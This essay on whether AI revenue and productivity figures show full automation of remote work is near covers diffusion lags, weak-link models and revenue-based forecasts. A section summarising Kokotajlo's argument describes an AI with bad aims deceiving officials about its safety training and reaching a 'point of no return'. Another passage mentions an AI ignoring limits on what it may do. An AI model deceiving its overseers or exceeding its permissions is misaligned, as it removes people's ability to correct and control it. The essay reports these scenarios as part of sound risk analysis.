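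Even in the standard example, electrification, part of the long delay also came from shortcomings in what suppliers offered rather than from slow adoption. Devine reports that in the early 1890s steam was still cheaper than electricity for factories that used a lot of power. For an owner who kept his steam engine for that reason, electricity wasn't yet the better technology. Power prices fell substantially only between 1914 and 1917, when electrification sped up.

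### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make such a delay look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains that a firm adopting a major new technology spends much of its effort on new procedures, training and software fixes. These are investments, but national accounts mostly don't count them.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. It buys an AI system and takes ten employees off their normal work for two years to reorganise how the firm operates. In the third year they return to their normal work, and the new way of working raises everyone's output by 15%.

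| Year | Employees reorganising | Measured output | Measured output per employee | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| 3 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

On the official measure, labour productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28% in the third year. The fall appears only because the measure leaves out what the ten employees were producing, which was worth about $1 million a year.

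The official statistics also exaggerate the later rise. By year 3 the firm is benefiting from $2 million of investment that they never counted. If that investment contributes $500,000 a year, only $1 million of the extra $1.5 million comes from greater efficiency. Leaving aside the cost of the AI, total factor productivity has risen by 10%, but the official measure shows 15%. On a graph, the measured line dips and then climbs above where it started, forming roughly a J shape.

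For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for the error, which in simplified form is:

error in measured total factor productivity growth = measured investment as a share of output × hidden investment per dollar of measured investment × (growth of capital − growth of investment)

Suppose measured AI investment is 1% of output and each dollar of it comes with $4 of hidden investment. If AI investment is growing by 50% a year and the stock of AI capital by 40%, official productivity growth is too low by 0.4 percentage points. If investment growth later slows to 10% and growth in the stock to 20%, the official figure is 0.4 points too high. The error disappears when both grow at the same rate, even if firms keep reorganising.

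Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could account for all of the shortfall in American growth in 2017 only if there had been between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment for each measured dollar. They thought this possible because earlier research had found that investors valued firms' computer capital at up to about $12 for each dollar spent on it. They still judged AI's effect at the time to be "small but growing".

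Computers give a better idea of how much the J-curve can hide. The 2021 version of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that counting the hidden investment in hardware and software puts total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 version's abstract puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004. The gap therefore widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which matters for economic policy but is too little to hide AI doing most remote work.

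The J-curve also doesn't explain low AI revenue, even if it explains weak productivity figures. A firm pays for its AI system while it reorganises, so the developer's sales should rise before the firm's productivity does.

It is also hard to tell the bottom of a J-curve from a technology that doesn't work very well, because productivity stalls in both cases. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI-assisted programming is at the bottom now, because firms have bought the tools but haven't yet learned to write precise specifications and check the results. That may be true, but only a later rise in productivity would settle it.

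### Two conclusions from the same lag

Amodei thinks the lag is real but short. He says that what models can do is growing on a fast exponential, and that their spread through the economy is on another, slightly behind it. He expects the spread to be "extremely fast, but not instant", and much faster than that of any earlier technology. He gives a 90% chance that his "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and expects AI to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years.

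Amodei's main evidence is Anthropic's revenue, which grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. He also says large banks and drug companies are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology. He has an interest in this view because his company sells the product, but the revenue is money that customers spent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the changes people and organisations make to use those products well. They expect these changes to take decades, as they did with electricity, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In later posts they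 defend this view by arguing that millions of people can have access to a product without changing how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption limits how fast AI improves, because developers learn what their systems get wrong partly by deploying them. Amodei thinks adoption follows capability. If he is right, AI could become able to do all remote work while most offices carry on much as before.

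Revenue is a late but usable sign of what AI can do if firms are a year or two behind its capabilities, but it shows very little if they are decades behind. Someone who believes in a lag of decades can reasonably expect gradual economic change, but can't also use low revenue to argue that AI is far from being able to do the work.

### How long the lag would have to be

Erdil's figure for the world's remote-work wages, $20 trillion, is about 190 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose the lag explained the whole gap. AI could then already earn $20 trillion, and sales would simply be running behind. If revenue follows potential revenue with a fixed delay, and both grow at the same rate, the delay is:

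years of delay = ln(190) / ln(annual growth factor)

Firms would have to be 4.8 years behind if revenue triples every year, 2.3 years behind if it grows tenfold every year, and 20 years behind if it grows by only 30% a year.

A fixed delay in adoption lowers revenue without slowing its growth, so it is a good explanation for low revenue only when that revenue is growing fast. The delay would slow growth only if it got longer, which could happen as sales move from startups to large food companies. Amodei guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

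Amodei's account of the lag doesn't explain the whole gap. If large companies are a year behind and revenue is growing tenfold a year, the delay accounts for a factor of ten. That leaves a factor of 19 to be explained by missing abilities, scarce chips and AI prices below human wages. Amodei would presumably accept this, since he agrees that human-level AI doesn't exist yet.

AI is also spreading much faster than electricity did. David's shares and Devine's horsepower figures imply that the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew about thirtyfold between 1899 and 1919, or roughly 19% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. So far the growth looks more like what Amodei describes, though someone who expects change to take decades can answer that programmers adopt AI unusually easily and that other workers will take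 much longer.

### Why offices may change faster than factories

A factory owner in 1900 had to wait for a building to wear out before replacing it with one designed for electric power. A remote worker's job, by contrast, needs little more than a computer and access to the firm's software. An AI system that could do the whole job could use the same accounts, answer the same emails and report to the same manager.

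This resembles the motor that turned the old shafts, which was fairly easy to install but brought only modest gains. However, that motor replaced a steam engine, and the people working the looms stayed. An AI system that replaced an employee would save most of a salary from the first month, so the firm wouldn't need to reorganise before it started paying for AI, though it might gain far more by reorganising later.

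Today's systems can't usually take over a whole job, so a firm has to divide each job into tasks for AI and tasks for people, and arrange for someone to pass work between them and check it. This is the kind of reorganisation that David described. Electrification is therefore a reasonable guide to how slowly firms adopt AI that does part of a job, but a poor guide to how they would adopt AI that does all of it. This supports Dwarkesh's claim that human-level AI would spread quickly. Current revenue may also understate what partly capable systems could do once firms reorganise around them.

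### Integration as a missing ability

Dwarkesh's comparison with a new employee is a useful way to sort the barriers.

| Barrier | What happens with a new employee | Would a more capable AI system reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting to data and software | She gets a login and finds her way around | Yes, mostly |
| Training other staff | Colleagues quickly learn what she is good at | Yes, if it is reliable and admits mistakes |
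| Reorganising work | She usually fits into an existing job | Yes, if it can do the whole job |
| Security approval | The firm checks her background and limits her access | Partly |
| Legal approval and liability | Contracts, employment law and insurance already cover her | Only a little |
| Waiting for a better version | The firm rarely expects a much better candidate next year | No, if AI keeps improving quickly |

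Much of what looks like an adoption lag is therefore time firms spend on work that a competent new employee would do herself. A firm that spends six months preparing its records for AI, for example, is making up for a system that can't use them as they are.

Whether this counts against AI's capability depends on the cost. Full automation of remote work requires AI to do the job at a cost employers would accept, including the cost of preparation. If the insurer prepares its records once and the system then handles claims for years, the preparation only delays adoption. If someone has to prepare the system again for every small task, as Dwarkesh's biologist would, the preparation costs more than the AI saves in wages, and the AI can't yet do the job in the sense full automation requires.

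Security and liability concerns would slow the adoption of even a fully capable system. Companies already clear new employees to see confidential files, often within weeks. They would probably need longer for their first AI worker, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. But once a company had approved one copy, it could use the same approval for thousands more.

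## The reply that most of the value arrives at the end

Some forecasters think most abilities are worth little until AI has nearly all of them, partly because the tasks AI can't do slow down the rest. If they're right, revenue and productivity could look unremarkable a year or two before full automation. This differs from slow adoption, which delays AI revenue without changing what each new ability is worth. Revenue and productivity could also look unremarkable if AI developers automate their own research long before other people's work, or keep their most capable systems to themselves.

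### The arithmetic of a partly automated job

Suppose a tax adviser works 40 hours a week and AI takes over 20 of them at no cost. If she spends the saved time on the work AI doesn't do, she can handle twice as many clients. If AI takes over 36 hours, her original workload takes her only four hours, so she can handle ten times as many. In general, if AI does a share s of a job's hours at no cost, output per human hour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

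| Share of hours AI does | Output per human hour |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2x |
| 90% | 10x |
| 99% | 100x |

Raising AI's share of a job's hours from 90% to 99% multiplies output per human hour by ten, as much as raising it from zero to 90% does. If the share rose from zero by ten points every year, output per human hour would grow by 11% in the first year, 20% in the fifth and 100% in the ninth, and in the tenth the job would no longer need a human.

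But even with this arithmetic, the early signs wouldn't be small. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Against that record, 11% across many jobs would be obvious.

Employers would also save on wages before AI does all the work. An employer who wants the same output as before saves half the wages when AI does half the hours, and 90% when it does 90%. Erdil puts the world's remote-work wages at $20 trillion a year, so AI that did half of that work would save employers $10 trillion a year. Competition might leave AI developers with a small part of this, but the fall in total wages would be hard to miss. The formula explains why growth would speed up towards the end, but it can explain why AI revenue is so low now only if AI does a small share of the hours.

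### Weak links across the economy

The tax adviser can use her extra capacity only if ten times as many people want tax advice. Across a whole economy, cheap output from some tasks is worth less when other tasks don't keep up. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. They still have to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

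Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output from some tasks still leaves total output finite. For two groups of tasks with outputs A and B, and weights a and b, total output Y follows:

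Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + b × B^((σ−1)/σ)

This is easiest to follow when σ is ½, because the formula becomes 1/Y = a/A + b/B. We can read 1/Y as the time it takes to produce one unit, which is the sum of the times for the two groups. If AI makes A unlimited, a/A falls to zero and only the time for B remains. When A accounted for a third of the cost, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5. For any σ below 1, the result is:

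gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP; earlier it was a share of one person's hours. This table applies the formula to several values of s.

| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| 33% (all cognitive work) | 1.19x | 1.5x | 3.4x |
| 90% | 2.7x | 10x | 1,000x |
| 99% | 7.2x | 100x | 1,000,000x |

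Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. With that value, AI that did all the cognitive work in the economy infinitely well would raise GDP by just under a fifth. They define cognitive work as anything a remote worker could do with a computer, which is close to the milestone in most of these forecasts. So GDP might not rise dramatically even after AI had reached that milestone.

However, the calculation holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that displaced cognitive workers produce nothing. The tax adviser, by contrast, moved her spare hours to the work she still had to do herself. If displaced workers could all move to the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1−σ) and the gain would be 78%. The actual gain is presumably somewhere in between, since a programmer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

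The model also implies that revenue can understate capability. When σ is below 1, customers don't buy enough extra of a cheaper task to make up for the lower price, so spending on the automated tasks shrinks as a share of GDP. With enough competition, AI companies could earn very little even if AI did a third of the economy's work.

Productivity could also lag because a firm replaces a person with a machine once the machine is slightly cheaper, so it saves almost nothing at first. If a bookkeeper costs $50,000 and an AI system costs $49,900, the firm gains $100 and the developer collects $49,900. The larger gains come later, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023.

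For that estimate, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main results, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. In any case, this delay, like the J-curve, can't explain low revenue.

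### When almost good enough is worth little

Weak links can also hold back a single job, because one badly done task can ruin the whole product. Economists describe this with an O-ring model, which multiplies the qualities of the tasks together. The model is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

If a job has ten tasks that all have to go right, an AI that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the whole job correctly only 35% of the time. At 99% per task, it succeeds 90% of the time. An employer who can't tell which third of the jobs were done correctly has to check all of them, so the less reliable system may be almost worthless for this work even though it looks 90% as good as a person. This version of the reply does predict modest revenue until late in the progress toward full automation, and it fits Dwarkesh's experience with his podcast tools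 fairly well.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that when a machine takes over a worker's easier tasks, the worker has more time to do the others well. The benefit of automating one task therefore depends on which others the firm has automated, and it may pay to automate several together or none. Firms would then adopt AI in jumps even if it improved smoothly. In the meantime, workers' income can rise because the tasks they still do become more valuable.

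*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on the order of tasks. Suppose AI can do the second and fourth steps of a job but a person must do the third. The work has to pass from AI to the person and back, and much of the saving disappears. Once AI can also do the third step, it can do the second through fourth without handing the work over.

*Workflows and Automation* considers what people learn by doing the work. An accountant who enters transactions herself may notice a suspicious payment that she would miss in a finished report. She therefore keeps entering some transactions even though AI could do it, so automating the first few tasks adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest of the related tasks adds more, because she no longer needs the practice.

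### How long the last tasks could take

Even if most of the value is in the last tasks, a forecaster still has to say when AI will be able to do them, and the weak-link models are compatible with a very long wait. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They compare cases where machines eventually do every task, where people always do a few percent of tasks, and where the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.

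If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. For 75 years, an economy that will eventually automate everything is indistinguishable from one that can't, and someone looking at GDP figures in 2090 would have little idea which one she was in. After that, growth explodes in the economy that automates everything, while in the other it falls back towards the slow rate at which people improve.

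A faster simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, income in the equations becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which no real economy could achieve. Growth therefore picks up decades before that point. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, quotes 13% for 2040 in the fastest scenario. Its author expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

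*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives another reason for a long wait. It models automation that depends on data, and in one version the human share of tasks falls as a power law. Suppose, for illustration, that people do 1/t of all tasks in year t. Their share is a half in year 2, a tenth in year 10 and a hundredth in year 100, so going from a tenth to a hundredth takes 90 years. If the share halved every year instead, that would take just over three years.

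Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti leave out what AI optimists consider most important. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. Companies seem to me to have an incentive to do this only if money can remove the bottleneck.

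Gans and Goldfarb's result strengthens Coey's point, because the reward for automating a task rises as that task becomes the bottleneck. For example, automating the tax adviser's last four hours is worth far more once AI does the other 36.

Coey also notes that the model treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It also leaves out digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. He admits that suggesting these additions is much easier than building a model with them.

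### Kokotajlo's case against using GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic growth might speed up too late to warn anyone. He criticized, among other things, a criterion that he attributes to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano expected a "slow takeoff", in which world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

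At 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, so Christiano's expectation implies that the economy would change conspicuously before the most extreme growth began. The warning could still be short, because three years of 3% growth followed by one year of 83% would also double output in four years.

AI's abilities would cause faster economic growth, so Kokotajlo thinks that using growth to forecast AI is like using temperature records to forecast how much fossil fuel people will burn. He cares about when we reach the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. The abilities that lead to this point may differ from those that speed up growth, and the two effects would follow after different delays. He sees no reason to expect faster growth and the point of no return to coincide.

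He then describes how the point of no return could come first:

- AI might master politics or war before it could run most of an economy. One system costing $1 million a day could advise a political faction, but automating millions of jobs requires AI that costs less than the workers.
- Faster growth requires new products and factories, which take years. An AI system with bad aims might only need to persuade officials that its safety training had worked.
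- People could do similar damage with weaker AI, for example by using it to win arguments about whether AI is safe, or persuasion tools could ruin public debate.
- Causing a catastrophe may simply be easier than speeding up world growth. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already do the former and none could do the latter.
- Research tools might improve so fast that far more dangerous systems exist by the time the early tools affect growth.
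- Rival powers might hoard their best AI instead of selling it.

He offers European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies. This one is loose because ships and guns didn't cause the later growth in the way AI's abilities would.

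Much of his argument concerns an event other than full automation. In one of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It could be dangerous, but it wouldn't have automated remote work, because no employer would pay that much for bookkeeping. Low revenue would correctly indicate that full automation hadn't arrived, but it would be poor evidence that the world was safe.

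Kokotajlo also answers the objection that AI has many more ways to be useful than to cause irreversible harm, so growth should come first. He suggests that speeding up growth might require automating 30% of human tasks, and that AI that could do this might already be capable of causing such harm. But he concedes that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than world GDP, so his case is stronger against GDP than against company data.

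### Whether AI research could come first

The possibility of runaway research is the part of Kokotajlo's argument that matters most for full automation. If AI could do AI research, it might acquire the remaining abilities quickly, and people watching growth in the rest of the economy would have little warning.

Erdil doesn't expect AI to automate research much earlier than other office jobs, because a researcher's job is just as messy. He and Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that most of a researcher's tasks depend on acting independently, handling images as well as text, and keeping track of a long project. AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs.

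Erdil adds that research needs data and computing for experiments as well as thought, so multiplying the thinking alone would soon stop helping. Many software improvements also work only on very large models, so researchers without more computing might not benefit from them. He calls these arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing no more than doubles. He thinks this is about as likely as not if his arguments fail, which implies roughly a 20% chance that they do.

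AI could speed up research considerably without doing a researcher's whole job. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how large the speed-up would have to be for progress to accelerate without any more researchers or computing. Better AI makes research more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The loop accelerates on its own if:

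return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points, so one point requires an efficiency gain of roughly 15%. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

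For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume the older model gave no uplift, meaning it didn't speed up engineers' work. Anthropic's staff later reported an uplift of 4x, which works out to 9% a point, compounded, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

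The difference between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty, so published numbers could support either conclusion. They consider the 4x figure very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found 1.4x to 2x, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. They also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

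A shortage of computing could also stop the loop after it had begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If Jones and Tonetti's formula applied to research, unlimited free researchers with the same computing would raise research output by only 19% if σ is 0.3, but to 3.4 times its original level if σ is 0.75. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing was inconclusive.

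Even a self-sustaining loop might not affect most jobs. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic output. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but not so easily whether an AI system would make a good manager. AI could therefore improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics while output elsewhere barely changed. A narrow system might eventually discover a way to learn on the job, and progress would then spread. Until that happened, full automation could be either close or distant, even if research was moving fast.

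### Systems that developers keep back

A developer may earn nothing from a capable system because it isn't selling it. In Kokotajlo's hoarding scenario, for example, a cold war between superpowers keeps most of the best AI research off the market.

A developer might also withhold a system because it is dangerous. Jones observes that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks sooner, because damaging one link can break a whole chain. AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack the financial system long before it could do most jobs. Developers would have reason to restrict it while its economic value was still modest.

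Internal use can also compete with sales. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When chips are scarce, a developer that uses them for its own research can't rent them to customers.

However, withholding models explains little of the present gap between revenue and wages. It delays revenue just as slow adoption does, so if revenue triples every year, the delay would again have to be almost five years to explain the whole gap. Holding back each new model for six months lowers revenue by a factor of only about 1.7. Developers also need revenue or investment to pay for computing, so hiding a system that could earn trillions would be expensive.

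Some systems that developers withhold on safety grounds wouldn't be ready for most jobs anyway. An employer would hesitate to hire a talented person who ignored limits on what she was allowed to do, and an AI system with the same fault lacks something full automation requires.

### What economic data could refute

The versions of this reply make different predictions about the years before full automation, and economic data can test some of them.

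| Version | What happens beforehand | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Partly automated jobs | Output per human hour rises sharply wherever AI does many of the hours | AI does half the hours in a job, but output and staffing barely change |
| Weak links across the economy | GDP rises slowly and spending on automated tasks stays small | AI earns trillions while people still do many essential tasks |
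| O-ring quality | Firms automate in jumps, and pay can rise for the tasks that remain | Adoption rises smoothly as AI becomes more reliable |
| Research first | AI improves faster and developers use more computing themselves, with little change elsewhere | Ordinary offices automate as early as AI laboratories |
| Withheld systems | Internal systems are far ahead of those on sale | Outside inspectors find no such lead |

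Only an inspection could settle the last of these, because a developer's revenue doesn't reveal what it has declined to sell.

A forecaster could also claim that AI will earn almost nothing until it can do everything. High revenue could refute this claim, but low revenue could not, because if it were true, revenue would be low whether full automation was one year away or fifty. OpenAI and Anthropic's run rate of about $105 billion is already hard to reconcile with the most extreme version. A forecaster who holds a milder version still needs other evidence, such as tests of the tasks AI fails at, to say that the last tasks will be automated soon.

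## The case that fast revenue growth means automation is near

Dwarkesh and Erdil treat revenue as a measure of how useful AI is, and infer that full automation is at least a decade away. Other forecasters accept this measure but expect full automation much sooner because revenue is growing so fast. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more than $1 billion of revenue and are growing much faster than 100% a year.

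### Six years to the size of the world economy

The two companies' combined run rate of $105 billion is roughly a thousandth of world GDP. Revenue that triples every year grows about tenfold every two years and a thousandfold in about six. On that trend, the developers' revenue would be as large as today's world economy by about 2032, according to You and Bye's calculation.

They say this is "not really a reasonable forecast", and they don't try to work out how AI revenue would translate into GDP. They use the calculation to argue that within six years, either revenue growth will have slowed or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy.

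On the same trend, the leading developers would match the largest technology companies' revenue within one or two years, and in less than four years their annual revenue would equal the amount the world economy now grows each year. The first milestone would prove little about automation, since Amazon and Apple reached that level without replacing most office workers. The second would be much harder to explain unless AI were doing a great deal of people's work.

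The date when AI revenue would match world GDP depends heavily on which growth rate we extend. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, used Anthropic's growth over the five and a half months to May 2026, which would multiply revenue by 85 if it lasted a year. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue alone would match world GDP in early 2028. If its revenue only tripled each year from the same starting point of $47 billion, that would happen in 2033. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, warns that such growth figures are averages over very short periods.

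### Stacked S-curves

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They rise slowly, then quickly, and level off once most of the likely customers have bought it. If a company keeps launching products with larger markets, the S-curves add up and total sales can look like steady exponential growth, which ends when the company has no next product.

AI revenue may be growing in a series of S-curves, according to You and Bye. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised its revenue to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, and growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. Programming agents may have started another S-curve when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. That curve could flatten within months, and revenue growth might then fall to twofold a year, then 50%, then the 20% to 30% typical of mature technology giants.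 Or AI might become good enough to run large projects, or to do office work outside programming, and start a new curve.

It is hard to tell when revenue growth is slowing. Epoch AI noted that after July 2025 Anthropic's growth seemed to have slowed from tenfold a year to sevenfold, and called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues". Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in one quarter.

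You and Bye also distinguish between revenue growth from better models and growth from diffusion, meaning more people adopting what already exists. Growth from better models can last as long as the models keep improving, whereas diffusion slows after a few years. Both have contributed so far. They expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow. If revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027 and progress then stopped, they think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. So revenue could reach a trillion dollars, given enough time, with only one more year of progress in AI.

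Wiblin gives mixed evidence on whether another large curve is coming. He says AI went from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" in experiments where it ran shops and a café. Nobody has a good way to measure whether AI's performance on messy tasks like these is catching up with its performance on tidy ones, such as programming, or falling further behind.

### The AI Futures Project's revenue method

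The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, uses revenue to predict a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group first based its forecast on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

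For the revenue method, the forecasters compare the leading developer's annualised revenue with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points, so they draw an exponential curve through the data and extend it. They guess how much the leading developer would be earning when the Automated Coder arrives, and find the score at which the curve reaches that revenue:

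ECI score needed = 161 + 15 × log₁₀(threshold revenue / current revenue)

They put the top score in August 2026 at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. They use that rate to convert the score into a date.

Suppose the threshold is $1 trillion a year, which is an illustrative number and not the group's own. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July 2026 was reportedly $65 billion, so its revenue would have to grow about 15-fold. That requires roughly 18 more points, or a score of 179, which AI would reach in about 14 months, in October 2027. If the threshold is $10 trillion, AI would need a score of 194, which it would reach in October 2028. A tenfold change in the threshold therefore moves the date by one year.

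The forecasters don't expect revenue to keep growing tenfold a year. They think Anthropic's growth will slow soon, and their median estimates of the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold. Slower growth delays the milestone and makes the choice of threshold matter more:

| Leading developer's revenue at the milestone | Date at 10x a year | Date at 6x a year | Date at 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
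| $100 billion | October 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 |
| $1 trillion | October 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| $10 trillion | October 2028 | May 2029 | March 2031 |

Growth may slow even more than assumed. Anthropic's booked revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, a pace of about 4.6x a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the company's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October. The run rate has therefore grown at a pace of only about 2.4x a year since July, although three months is a short period and the July figure came from the press.

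The forecasters link revenue to ECI rather than to the calendar, so they can account for changes in the speed of AI progress. If companies built data centres more slowly and ECI rose by only 7.5 points a year, the date for a $1 trillion threshold would move from October 2027 to December 2028. If AI sped up its own development, the date would come sooner.

But a developer can also earn more without improving its models, by raising prices or by giving customers computing power that it had been using for research. The forecasters say the fitted curve leaves this out, and that they adjust for it by judgement when they choose their numbers. The curve also implies that revenue would stop growing if ECI stopped rising, which You and Bye don't expect. Some of the growth that the curve attributes to better models therefore came from diffusion.

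### Why the forecasters prefer coding uplift

The AI Futures Project gives more weight to coding uplift than to revenue. Its forecasters think it is clearer how much an Automated Coder would speed up coding than how much revenue it would bring in. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability.

In the simple version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and a threshold of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Using the 32x threshold that the group's full model suggests adds less than four months, whereas a tenfold error in the revenue threshold adds 15 months if revenue grows sixfold a year.

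However, nobody knows today's uplift very well. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, and starting from 1.2x gives May 2029. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Forecasters know current revenue fairly well but have to guess what level would mean full automation. They have a better idea of that level for uplift, but uncertainty about its current value alone moves the date by 20 months.

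Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date for the Automated Coder, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and the group concedes that wanting to confirm their existing views may have influenced their choices. The methods also share assumptions about how fast AI is improving. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, thinks the model is too confident. He puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

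An Automated Coder would still leave most remote work to people. The AI Futures Project expects it to speed up AI research and lead to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A reader commenting on the group's update gives Kokotajlo's median date for such AI as November 2028. Someone who doubts, as Erdil does, that AI research can be automated so far ahead of other work could accept the group's date for the Automated Coder and still expect full automation much later. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

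### Revenue without better AI

Some readers of the update distrust its revenue method most. One argues that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from companies' trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so revenue could keep growing even if AI's abilities didn't improve. Another points out that a developer can sell far more AI without getting much closer to a system that works without human programmers.

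Revenue from trial projects is a reasonable worry, because a firm may pay for a year and then cancel. If enough firms cancelled, revenue would visibly drop.

The financing objection applies better to chip makers than to AI developers. When a chip company invests in a developer that then buys its chips, this raises the chip company's sales but not the developer's. The developer's revenue would be inflated if its own customers were spending investors' money on AI that didn't pay off, as some startups probably are.

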